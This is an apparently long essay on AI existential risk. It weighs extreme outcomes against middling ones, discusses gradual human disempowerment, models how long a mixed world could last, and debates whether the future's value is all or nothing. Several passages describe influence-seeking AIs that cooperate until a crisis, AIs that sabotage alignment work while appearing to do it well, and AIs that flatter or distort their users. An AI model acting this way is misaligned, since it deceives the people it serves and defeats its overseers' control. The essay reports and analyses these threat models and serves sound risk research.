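The argument from stakes doesn't require extreme outcomes to be likely. Tobias Baumann, who writes about reducing future suffering, examines this argument in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* He uses the term "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" for the idea that extreme outcomes should dominate our calculations. He focuses mainly on suffering, but the same analysis applies to lost value.

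Let S(α) be the expected suffering that comes from the worst fraction α of possible futures, so that S(1) is the expected suffering from all of them. The ratio S(α)/S(1) is then the share of expected suffering that comes from the worst futures. Baumann suggests a few tests, with thresholds that he admits are arbitrary. The hypothesis might mean that the worst 1 per cent of futures account for more than half of expected suffering, or S(0.01)/S(1) > 0.5, or it might mean that the worst 5 per cent account for more than 80 per cent. If there are 100 equally likely futures, and 99 contain one unit of suffering each while one contains 100 units, the worst future accounts for 100 of 199 units, or 50.3 per cent, which just passes the first test.

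Another possible test uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. It is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering, and close to 1 if a few futures contain nearly all of it. Baumann suggests a threshold of 0.75 and, for comparison, puts the coefficient for global income at 0.61 to 0.68.

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on how the causes of suffering combine. If many independent causes add up, suffering follows a normal distribution, which extremes do not dominate, but if they multiply, it follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very bad cases. Baumann finds multiplication plausible because the amount of suffering might depend on, for example, the degree of conflict multiplied by a factor for how people's values are distributed. How concentrated the suffering is in the worst cases then depends on the spread,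 σ. The Gini coefficient is 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2.

Those figures make the hypothesis look more secure than it is. When σ is 2, a lognormal distribution easily passes the Gini test but fails the other two, because the worst 1 per cent of futures account for only about 37 per cent of expected suffering and the worst 5 per cent for about 64 per cent. It passes all three only when σ reaches about 2.5. A future one standard deviation worse than the median contains 7 times as much suffering as the median when σ is 2, and 12 times as much when σ is 2.5, and nobody can estimate the future precisely enough to tell those apart.

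Baumann also considers more familiar harms. War deaths have a long-tailed distribution, so preventing the largest wars may deserve most of the attention. Severe disasters also matter disproportionately. The case is less clear for crime, where police forces spend much, but not all, of their budgets on the worst offences.

Future suffering might be more lopsided than any of these. Most possible futures contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible, so the worst futures could contain many orders of magnitude more. People have also identified specific ways extreme suffering could come about, such as an agent carrying out a large-scale threat. Baumann isn't convinced by either point, because the harm from wars and crimes also spans many orders of magnitude and he thinks large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialise. He recommends devoting a significant fraction of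 resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes, which is a much weaker conclusion than the name of the hypothesis suggests.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why the argument is still powerful for AI. Suppose an extreme outcome has a 5 per cent chance and a loss of 1,000, and a middling one has a 45 per cent chance and a loss of 20. The expected losses are 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and 0.45 × 20 = 9. The middling outcome is nine times as likely, but its expected loss is less than a fifth as large. It would have the larger expected loss only if its loss exceeded 50 ÷ 0.45, or about 111, which is roughly a ninth of the extreme loss.

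If the chance of the extreme outcome were below 0.9 per cent, rather than 5 per cent, the middling outcome would matter more. But being unsure of the figure doesn't automatically make the middling outcome matter more. Someone who thinks 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent are equally plausible should use the average, 5.05 per cent, and will get nearly the same answer. To change the answer, they need a reason to think the higher estimate is wrong. MacAskill, who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares greatly overstate the danger, still gives 1 to 40 per cent as an example of a high but not extremely high risk of AI takeover.

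The reasoning becomes suspect when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are astronomical. Critics compare it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however doubtful you are. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that an existential catastrophe would cause the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Nobody could detect so small a change, or even be confident that a project hadn't *raised* the risk by the same amount. A project said to reduce the risk by that little might be Pascalian in this sense, even though a 5 per cent risk is not.

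Baumann adds that these wagers usually concern one particular way things could go badly, and leave out the ways nobody has thought of. Someone can therefore consistently think that extreme outcomes dominate and still prefer measures that help across many futures.

A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog challenges the size of the stakes. Suppose that this century is worth v, the next 2v, the third 3v and so on, and that humanity faces the same risk r of existential catastrophe in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv/r. If r is 20 per cent, eliminating the risk for one century is worth 5v, which is a great deal but not astronomical, because a later catastrophe would probably soon destroy what people had saved. In this model, someone who thinks the risk is higher should value reducing it *less*. But this limit depends on the risk staying high. If AI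 is dangerous mainly during one transition, surviving it could secure a very long future.

Where effort should go also depends on how easily each expected loss can be reduced. Baumann points out that some futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent. In the example above, suppose that some amount of work could lower the chance of the extreme outcome from 5 to 4.9 per cent, reducing the expected loss by 1 point. If the same work could instead reduce the middling loss from 20 to 17, the expected loss would fall by 1.35 points. Someone could therefore accept that extreme outcomes account for most of the expected loss and still reasonably choose to work on middling ones.

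### Which mistakes can people learn from?

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) distinguishes between endurable disasters, which people can recover from or learn to cope with, and terminal ones. People learned to manage epidemics, industrial accidents and wars by trial and error. The institutions and attitudes that developed this way may be badly suited to a disaster that nobody survives. Bostrom concludes that humanity has to foresee such threats and pay to prevent them before any has happened. If later generations will correct most middling mistakes anyway, foresight is most valuable when applied to extreme outcomes.

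Yudkowsky uses space probes to illustrate the problem in his essay on irretrievability. NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so they could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Being able to correct errors makes a project safer, but it doesn't help with an error that destroys that ability.

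He thinks AI has the same weakness, and that experience with earlier systems will not remove it. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a co-worker, Bob, would make a trustworthy dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Researchers can likewise test AI safely only while it is too weak to take over, and must then rely on those results once it is strong enough to do so.

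Critics mostly accept that there will be a first dangerous attempt, but disagree about how much earlier lessons will help. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay calls this a quantitative question that the essay doesn't settle. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all the work people could do beforehand, including with help from strong AI, will be insufficient. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier argues that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. Careful engineers can lose a space probe despite good tests, but engineers also land probes successfully, so the example doesn't resolve the disagreement.

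Slow progress in AI would make a fatal mistake easier to foresee, though no less fatal. If each generation of AI is only slightly stronger than the last, the final safe test will resemble the first dangerous use. If AI improves greatly within months, researchers will have little time to learn from one system before they have to trust the next.

The argument from recovery has a different weakness, which is that some muddles are permanent too. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the examples of deciding which values to build into powerful AI and designing the first global institutions. Later generations might be unable to undo a mistake in either, even one that reduced humanity's potential by only, say, a fifth.

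In the invented example, the middling outcome had an expected loss of 9. If people could later undo nine tenths of the damage, only 0.9 would remain, and foresight would add little. If they could undo none of it, the full 9 would remain, still well below the 50 points at stake in the extreme outcome, so permanence alone doesn't make the middling outcome the higher priority. But a permanent loss of a fifth of humanity's potential would be 200 points on the same scale, and a 45 per cent chance of that has an expected loss of 90.

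## Slow decline and the stability of a muddle

A muddle could also end badly without anyone making a single fatal mistake. On this third view, people might spend decades in a mixed world, growing richer and arguing about whether AI is good for them, while slowly losing the ability to decide what happens next. Its supporters agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that change may be gradual, and with Yudkowsky and Soares that the outcome may be extreme. If this view is right, the muddle is mostly a transitional stage, and what matters is how long it lasts and where it leads.

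### Christiano's whimper and bang

The idea goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways of losing control. In one, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whichever works. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the whole system becomes too complex for them to correct. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer.

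The slow decline creates the conditions for the other scenario, "going out with a bang", in which training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They make themselves useful for as long as that serves them. Meanwhile, society automates so much that it could no longer recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and the influence-seeking systems have no further reason to cooperate.

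Christiano warned even then that this picture assumes AI spreads widely before it fails. If AI improved fast enough, he wrote, the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory. He now seems to expect something closer to this faster scenario. In November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he meant that AI systems pursue goals of their own and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a lone person trying to stop the US military.

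Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The two figures are compatible because an AI that could take over might not do so. If he is right, there may not be time for a slow decline.

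### Why institutions work for people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how a slow decline could work. It argues that states, economies and cultures broadly give people what they want, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

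A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If it treats them badly enough, they may strike, leave, refuse orders or revolt. Companies need workers and have to pay them, which lets those workers buy what companies sell. Ideas and customs depend on people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would tend to die out with them.

AI could remove all three constraints. A government that taxes AI companies and automates its offices and police has less to fear from unhappy citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil, whose rulers have less reason to answer to taxpayers. If wages become a small part of total income, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. If AI produces most of the stories, arguments and companionship, ideas can spread without benefiting the people who hold them.

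Slow decline can happen without anyone intending it and without any AI seeking power. A company that insists on human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to a faster one. Each decision to hand a task to AI can be sensible for whoever makes it.

People can usually repair one institution by using another. When factories treated workers badly, for example, the workers could vote for new labour laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this will stop working if the economy, culture and the state all decline together. Suppose AI companies become very rich. They can lobby for looser rules and pay for content that makes automated decisions seem normal. Voters who are used to such decisions accept more of them. The state then comes to rely on the companies for taxes and administration, so it is less able to restrain them, and they grow richer.

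The result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. It might even lead to extinction, because keeping people alive and flourishing takes resources that could be used for other things. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz calls this the baseline scenario even if people solve alignment, and thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long.

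A decline becomes a catastrophe when it leaves people permanently disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. They could still be numerous and prosperous. Depending heavily on AI is not enough to meet this definition. A country that lets AI run its hospitals but keeps doctors who could take over again is still in an intermediate state.

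### Damage that builds up

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that may keep running smoothly while people lose their role in it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes one that breaks down. She calls a risk "decisive" if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. An "accumulative" risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

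Decisive and accumulative catastrophes differ in their causes as well as their speed. A decisive catastrophe starts from one system, which reaches almost everything at once and grows stronger with each step, so nothing checks it. An accumulative one starts from many systems, each of which damages only a few parts of society. As the damage spreads along the connections between those parts and combines, society gets worse at correcting itself, and a shock it would once have absorbed becomes fatal.

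Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Faked videos have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and household devices are easy to hack. People could live with any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments busy at home fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

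One objection to Kasirzadeh's account is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. That is a good reason to expect trouble to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. The same connections carried vaccines, and most economies recovered within a few years. The step from a terrible collapse to an unrecoverable one is the least secure part of her argument. Influence-seeking AIs of the kind Christiano describes would make that step more plausible, since they would still be there after the collapse.

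### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on how AI could concentrate power, made the most detailed case against Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that some will still own capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition among easily copied AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also decide which culture gets made, because they would pay for it.

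Davidson therefore expects a few people to end up with far too much power, rather than everyone ending up with none. He can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control if their AIs were aligned, since they could ask a truthful assistant whether they were about to lose it. He guesses that humanity as a whole losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

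In *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answers that people can formally own something without really controlling it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king once had a good deal of say over the money, but now has almost none. Property also depends on a state to enforce it. Another participant in the exchange adds that someone who can still work can survive losing their savings, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. A population that lived entirely off investments would be in the pensioner's position.

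Kulveit also disputes the claim about culture. Consumers choose what to buy, but culture largely forms their preferences. He notes that people in India and Pakistan with very little money run anonymous accounts that influence American political debate and sometimes Elon Musk. Davidson replies that humans will own the AIs that produce culture. Human ownership doesn't help much if the owners are shareholders in companies that compete to produce whatever holds people's attention.

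The deepest disagreement is about what an aligned AI would be aligned to. Kulveit expects a government's AIs to serve the institution, whose interests differ from those of the officials nominally in charge. If they served the president personally instead, a republic would become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that some would knowingly accept a bargain in which they enjoyed wealth and power for a hundred years and their AI did as it pleased afterwards. Others would then have to do the same to stay competitive.

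Davidson's objection seems strong against the claim that *every* human would lose power, because a small elite has the means and the motive to protect itself. Everyone else has much less reason to be reassured. A permanent oligarchy could also count as an existential catastrophe, so his objection mostly replaces one bad outcome with another.

### Would people let it happen?

A slow decline gives people time to notice it. Davidson argues that they will understand the problem much better once the decline has begun, and will have powerful AI to help them, so most of the work can wait. A coup or a sudden takeover, by contrast, may be impossible to fix by the time anyone notices it.

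One commenter in the exchange thinks the history of kings counts against Kulveit on how quietly power can slip away. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. On this reading, other countries would surrender peacefully to their AIs only after some AIs had taken over violently elsewhere. Another comment describes a gentler cause, which is persuasion. The wittiest writers of the eighteenth century were mostly not great aristocrats, and the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire and was partly persuaded. AI writers could persuade people in the same way, although people who wanted to keep their power could pay for their own AI writers.

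Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out resistance. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse and citizens are mostly passive. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička thinks the next workers to lose their jobs may be better at organising, because many of them will be skilled professionals. He also expects countries to diverge and thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over how companies use AI.

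These are fair criticisms, but resistance doesn't reliably help the people who resist. The machine-breakers didn't stop the machines. Kulveit and colleagues suppose that AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolt, and such forces would not include soldiers who might refuse to fire. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives. In Christiano's story, conflict is one of the shocks that turn a slow decline into a sudden collapse. Resistance is therefore a reason to expect a less predictable path, which would only sometimes be safer.

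### Models and early measurements

Several researchers have begun to model parts of the argument. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which bears on Davidson's point about having time to respond, models an economy in which companies choose how many humans and how many machines to employ. If companies mix the two, steady progress in AI can reduce the human share of each company smoothly. But if the economy has already split into human-only and machine-only companies, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human-only ones all at once. Suppose, for illustration, that human-only companies make a product for £10 and that the machine-only companies' cost falls from £10.20 to £9.90. Under perfect competition, every buyer switches to the machine-only companies. Gradual technical progress can thus lead to sudden displacement, and employment figures might give little warning.

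Income can be just as misleading. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that in a competitive economy, wages can rise while workers' share of income falls. If output doubles from 100 to 200 and labour's share drops from 60 to 40 per cent, total wages rise from 60 to 80. Workers would feel better off while the economy depended on them less, which is what Christiano predicted in 2019. The same paper offers Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund for its citizens, as a counterexample to the gloomy comparison with oil states. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that countries should build such arrangements while citizens still have leverage.

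At the level of a single person, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who takes advice from an AI whose influence over them can grow. Its index of disempowerment is

Disempowerment = (what the person could have attained alone) − (what they can now expect to attain),

with both terms judged by the person's original goals. If they could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 7, the index is 3. An adviser who helps them lowers it. The model covers people who keep their goals but lose the power to achieve them. It leaves out people whose goals the AI changes, which is the case that Kulveit's argument about culture mostly concerns.

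*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds some evidence from real use. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more common in personal matters such as relationships and became more frequent over time. Even a rate that low means many conversations when more than a billion people use AI. The study looked at individual conversations, however, and it treats the loss of influence over whole institutions as a more permanent and structural problem. It suggests that the two are linked, because teams of humans and AIs might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflected human values less well.

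Subramanyam Sahoo models the institutional side in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). In the model, governments delegate decisions to AI because people are slower. Officials then lose skills they no longer practise, and taking decisions back becomes harder. How fast this would happen depends largely on how quickly officials lose those skills, which people could measure.

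In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) suggest tracking two things. The first is the human share of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. On a board of five that decides by majority, two AI members can't settle anything without a human, but three can. The second is whether an organisation still has the expertise to restore human decision-making if it needs to. Measuring both regularly would test the theory of gradual disempowerment far better than writing another scenario.

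### How long could a muddle last?

A simple model makes these arguments easier to compare. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year a muddled world has a 3 per cent chance of entering a lasting bad state and a 5 per cent chance of entering a lasting good one. Its exit rate, the yearly chance that it leaves the muddle for either state, is then 8 per cent. Its chance of staying muddled for 20 years is 0.92²⁰, or 19 per cent. The remaining 81 per cent divides in the ratio of 3 to 5, so after 20 years 30 per cent of such worlds are in a lasting bad state and 51 per cent are in a lasting good one.

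If the rates never change, every muddle ends eventually, and the chance that it ends badly is 3 ÷ (3 + 5), or 37.5 per cent. Cutting the bad rate from 3 to 2 per cent a year lowers this chance to 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or 28.6 per cent, so a cut of one percentage point changes the final outcome for about one world in eleven. Raising the good rate from 5 to 7.5 per cent a year would have the same effect.

Halving both rates makes the muddle last longer, with 44 per cent of worlds still in it after 20 years, but leaves the eventual chance of a bad end at 37.5 per cent. In this model, slowing everything down helps only if people use the extra time to improve the odds.

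Real exit rates would change over time, and the theories above differ mainly on how. On Kasirzadeh's account, the bad rate should rise. The bad rate is the chance of a serious shock multiplied by the chance that society can't recover from it. A 10 per cent chance of a shock each year and a 30 per cent chance that society can't recover give the original 3 per cent. If years of accumulated damage raised the chance of not recovering to 60 per cent, the bad rate would double to 6 per cent. Kulveit's argument implies that the good rate should also fall, because people who have lost influence can't carry out reforms. Suppose that after ten years the bad rate rises to 6 per cent and the good rate falls to 2 per cent. The eventual chance of a bad end is then 54 per cent.

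Davidson's argument for waiting implies the opposite trend. If people did nothing for ten years and then, with better understanding and better AI, cut the bad rate to 1 per cent, the eventual chance of a bad end would be 28.5 per cent, almost the same as if they cut the rate to 2 per cent today. Waiting is reasonable if later work would be twice as effective and the early years are fairly safe. Christiano's figure for the coming year suggests that they aren't. If the bad rate were 10 per cent every year and the good rate stayed at 5 per cent, more than half of all muddles would end badly within the ten years.

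Progress on alignment could raise or lower the exit rates. Davidson thinks a world with *slightly* misaligned AI is unstable, because people will set millions of AIs to work on alignment. If those AIs are good enough to make progress, each generation will help to align the next. If they aren't, they may sabotage the work, or simply do it badly while appearing to do it well. Both exit rates would then be high, and the muddle would be short. He allows that mild misalignment might persist if people came to prefer it. In his strongest version of the opposing case, hundreds of companies sell AIs that flatter their users, and people adopt beliefs that justify handing over control.

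To have an even chance of lasting a century, a muddle would need a combined exit rate of about 0.7 per cent a year, less than a tenth of the figure in the example. The rate might be that low if AI stopped improving, or if several countries stayed strong enough to prevent any one system from spreading everywhere. Jedlička's expectation that countries will diverge supports the second possibility, since a change has to become global before it is permanent. But such a balance would have to survive every crisis and every new generation of AI.

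The model also leaves out the possibility that a muddle ends because people make some of its features permanent, such as an unfair division of resources in space, without making the future terrible. If that had a 2 per cent chance each year, alongside the original 3 per cent chance of a bad ending and 5 per cent chance of a good one, 30 per cent of muddles would end badly, 50 per cent would end well, and 20 per cent would become permanently mediocre.

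## Is the value of the future all or nothing?

How much a permanently mediocre future matters depends on how likely one is. If nearly every lasting future is either superb or close to worthless, people who care about the long term can concentrate on avoiding the worthless ones. But if lasting futures vary smoothly in value, a muddled future with 60 per cent of the possible value is an enormous loss, and preventing it may be as important as preventing extinction.

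### Bostrom's rule and his condition for it

Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is easy to use because it ignores how good the OK outcome is.

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, questioned that simplification. He agreed that humanity's long-term potential matters most, but argued that other lasting changes to the world's path might protect it as well as preventing catastrophes does. The US Constitution's framers, for instance, could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to change.

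Bostrom answered in an email that Beckstead published. Many such changes already count as existential catastrophes, Bostrom wrote, because becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state is one. He added that the concept works better the more cleanly the likely futures divide into excellent and terrible ones, and that people need a more complicated calculation if many plausible scenarios vary continuously in value.

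He suggested that the condition might hold because extinction is clearly different from survival, and because many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. But he also allowed that global values and coordination could vary more or less continuously, and that the final outcome could vary with them. So even in 2013 Bostrom was less committed to an all-or-nothing future than the rule suggests.

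### Two ways to improve the future

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's condition into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy. It concerns the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, possible futures form one cluster at low or near-zero value and another at high positive value, with little probability in between, and nothing anyone does can move an outcome outside them. The second part makes the claim much stronger, because middling futures could be unlikely by default but still achievable.

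To show why this matters, they compare any action x with a baseline action b, in which someone just wastes the time or money they control. Pₓ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe after action x, and Kₓ is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action's gain in expected value is

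(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from raising the value of survival. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 81 per cent and the value of survival from 50 to 51. Its existential impact is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and its trajectory impact is 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, so the modest improvement in the value of survival adds more than the reduction in risk.

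If Dichotomy is true, that kind of improvement is never available, because K can hardly change. An action that is among the best overall must then also be among the best at reducing existential risk, which is how MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy only with two further assumptions, which they don't dispute: people can change the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount, and differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters.

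Their main example against Maxipok imagines a world in which advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

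Suppose survival without the world government is worth 1. The probability of survival is 0.99 without the government (P_b) and 1 with it (Pₓ), and the value of survival is 1 without it (K_b) and 0.95 with it (Kₓ). Forming the government therefore has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, for a net effect of −0.04. Anyone following Maxipok would still form it, because it raises the probability of survival.

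The result depends on the figures. If the extinction risk were 6 per cent, eliminating it would be worth the 5 per cent loss. The example also assumes that the loss is permanent. If later generations relaxed the controls after a few centuries, the loss would be negligible compared with the value of the whole future. The example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often people will face such a choice.

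### Would good societies converge?

One defence of Dichotomy develops Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best path. Any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of its potential might go on to achieve 90 per cent, while the rest drift towards zero, much as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape.

MacAskill and Assadi test this idea by imagining an immortal dictator who rules the world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care. If moral knowledge changes people's motives, the dictator could refuse to hear the arguments and so keep the same wishes. The dictator would also have no competitors, so competition between societies wouldn't force any particular outcome.

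A better argument for convergence is based on how people's spending changes as they get richer. Suppose someone's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. The benefit of each extra unit spent on themselves falls quickly, while the benefit of each extra unit spent on moral causes stays roughly constant. For example, if f(x) is the natural logarithm of x and g(y) is y/1,000, this person spends their first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on moral causes. With 2,000 units they would give away half, and with a billion they would give away nearly all of it. In a very rich civilisation, most resources could therefore go to moral causes even if people's moral concern were weak.

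Some people may want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest, their combined demand for resources has no limit, even though any one of them would be content once ahead of the rest. Sincere moral concern can also be misguided, as when a devout civilisation fills space with temples to its god.

One commenter partially defends convergence, arguing that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should agree more as they share evidence. Sharing evidence wouldn't bring together someone who specifically wants to help chickens and someone who specifically wants to help cows, since no new fact would settle their dispute. And people who did agree might all be mistaken, in which case surviving futures would still cluster, but around a much lower value.

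### Does value have a ceiling?

Near-best futures would also be common if they were easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi consider views on which the value of an outcome is f(total wellbeing), where f always rises but levels off below some maximum. One such function, the hyperbolic tangent, gives a total wellbeing of 3 a value of 0.995 and a total of 30 a value of almost 1, so making a good civilisation ten times larger adds almost nothing.

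The idea that value has a ceiling is strongly intuitive. Imagine a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to live as they like, in a world without war where nature has recovered. Few people would risk this for something better if the gamble had a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. MacAskill made the point more sharply in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025). Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² stars. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, a utopia confined to our solar system has less than one part in 10²² of all possible value, which he finds hard to believe. He also thinks the alternatives have serious problems, and called the whole subject "a mess".

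A ceiling supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, yet high enough that the present world isn't already there, since otherwise survival would add little. A stranger difficulty arises if the total includes everyone who has ever lived anywhere, because the value of helping someone today would then depend on how happy ancient societies and distant aliens were. If there are very many aliens, nothing humanity does will change the total much. Value would be almost linear over the small range humanity can affect, so someone who believed in the ceiling would act much as if there were none.

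Suffering poses a more serious problem. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, even though a utopia ten times as large may not seem ten times as good. If badness has no floor, bad futures can differ enormously from one another, and making a terrible one less terrible could be extremely valuable. A hell that filled 10²² star systems could also be so bad that even a minuscule chance of it would outweigh the value of a single-system utopia and make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A view with that implication would be a strange basis for a rule about securing survival.

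### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining defence allows that value may grow without limit and that societies may differ, but holds that the best way to use matter and energy is vastly better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. Their threshold is that the best uses must be worth, on average, over a thousand times as much as the other likely uses that do some good. If so, a civilisation that made valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other civilisation would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

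Whether the value of the future is all or nothing depends on what future people are likely to make. The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't show that it is. Car companies make working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

Human experience gives mixed evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky valued a few seconds of bliss during his epilepsy at ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so large increases in the stimulus produce small increases in sensation. Pleasure may partly work the same way.

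MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment in which someone chooses between ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of their life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so a person who would choose the ten good years seems to think that the best possible experience isn't much more than a thousand times as good as the best they have known.

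That is weak evidence about the limits of value, because nobody making the choice has had the best possible experience. Evolution also had no reason to make people as happy as possible, so other kinds of mind might be capable of much greater happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this defence, which seems right given how little anyone knows about such minds.

### Divided resources and uncertain theories

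Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space. Suppose that people who want to make valorium hold 30 per cent of all resources, and that everyone else gets a thousandth as much value per unit of resources. The future then has 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001, or just over 30 per cent, of its possible value. Value would rise steadily with the first group's share, and people might be able to influence the shares before space settlement begins. This is the most persuasive argument against Dichotomy because it works even if the best uses of resources are extraordinarily good.

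A commenter replies that division could *support* Dichotomy if there were very many groups, because their differences would average out. If each group independently has an even chance of using its resources well, the share used well has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points with four equal groups, but only half a point with 10,000. With that many groups, nearly every surviving civilisation would achieve about half its potential, and the main task would be to survive until the division.

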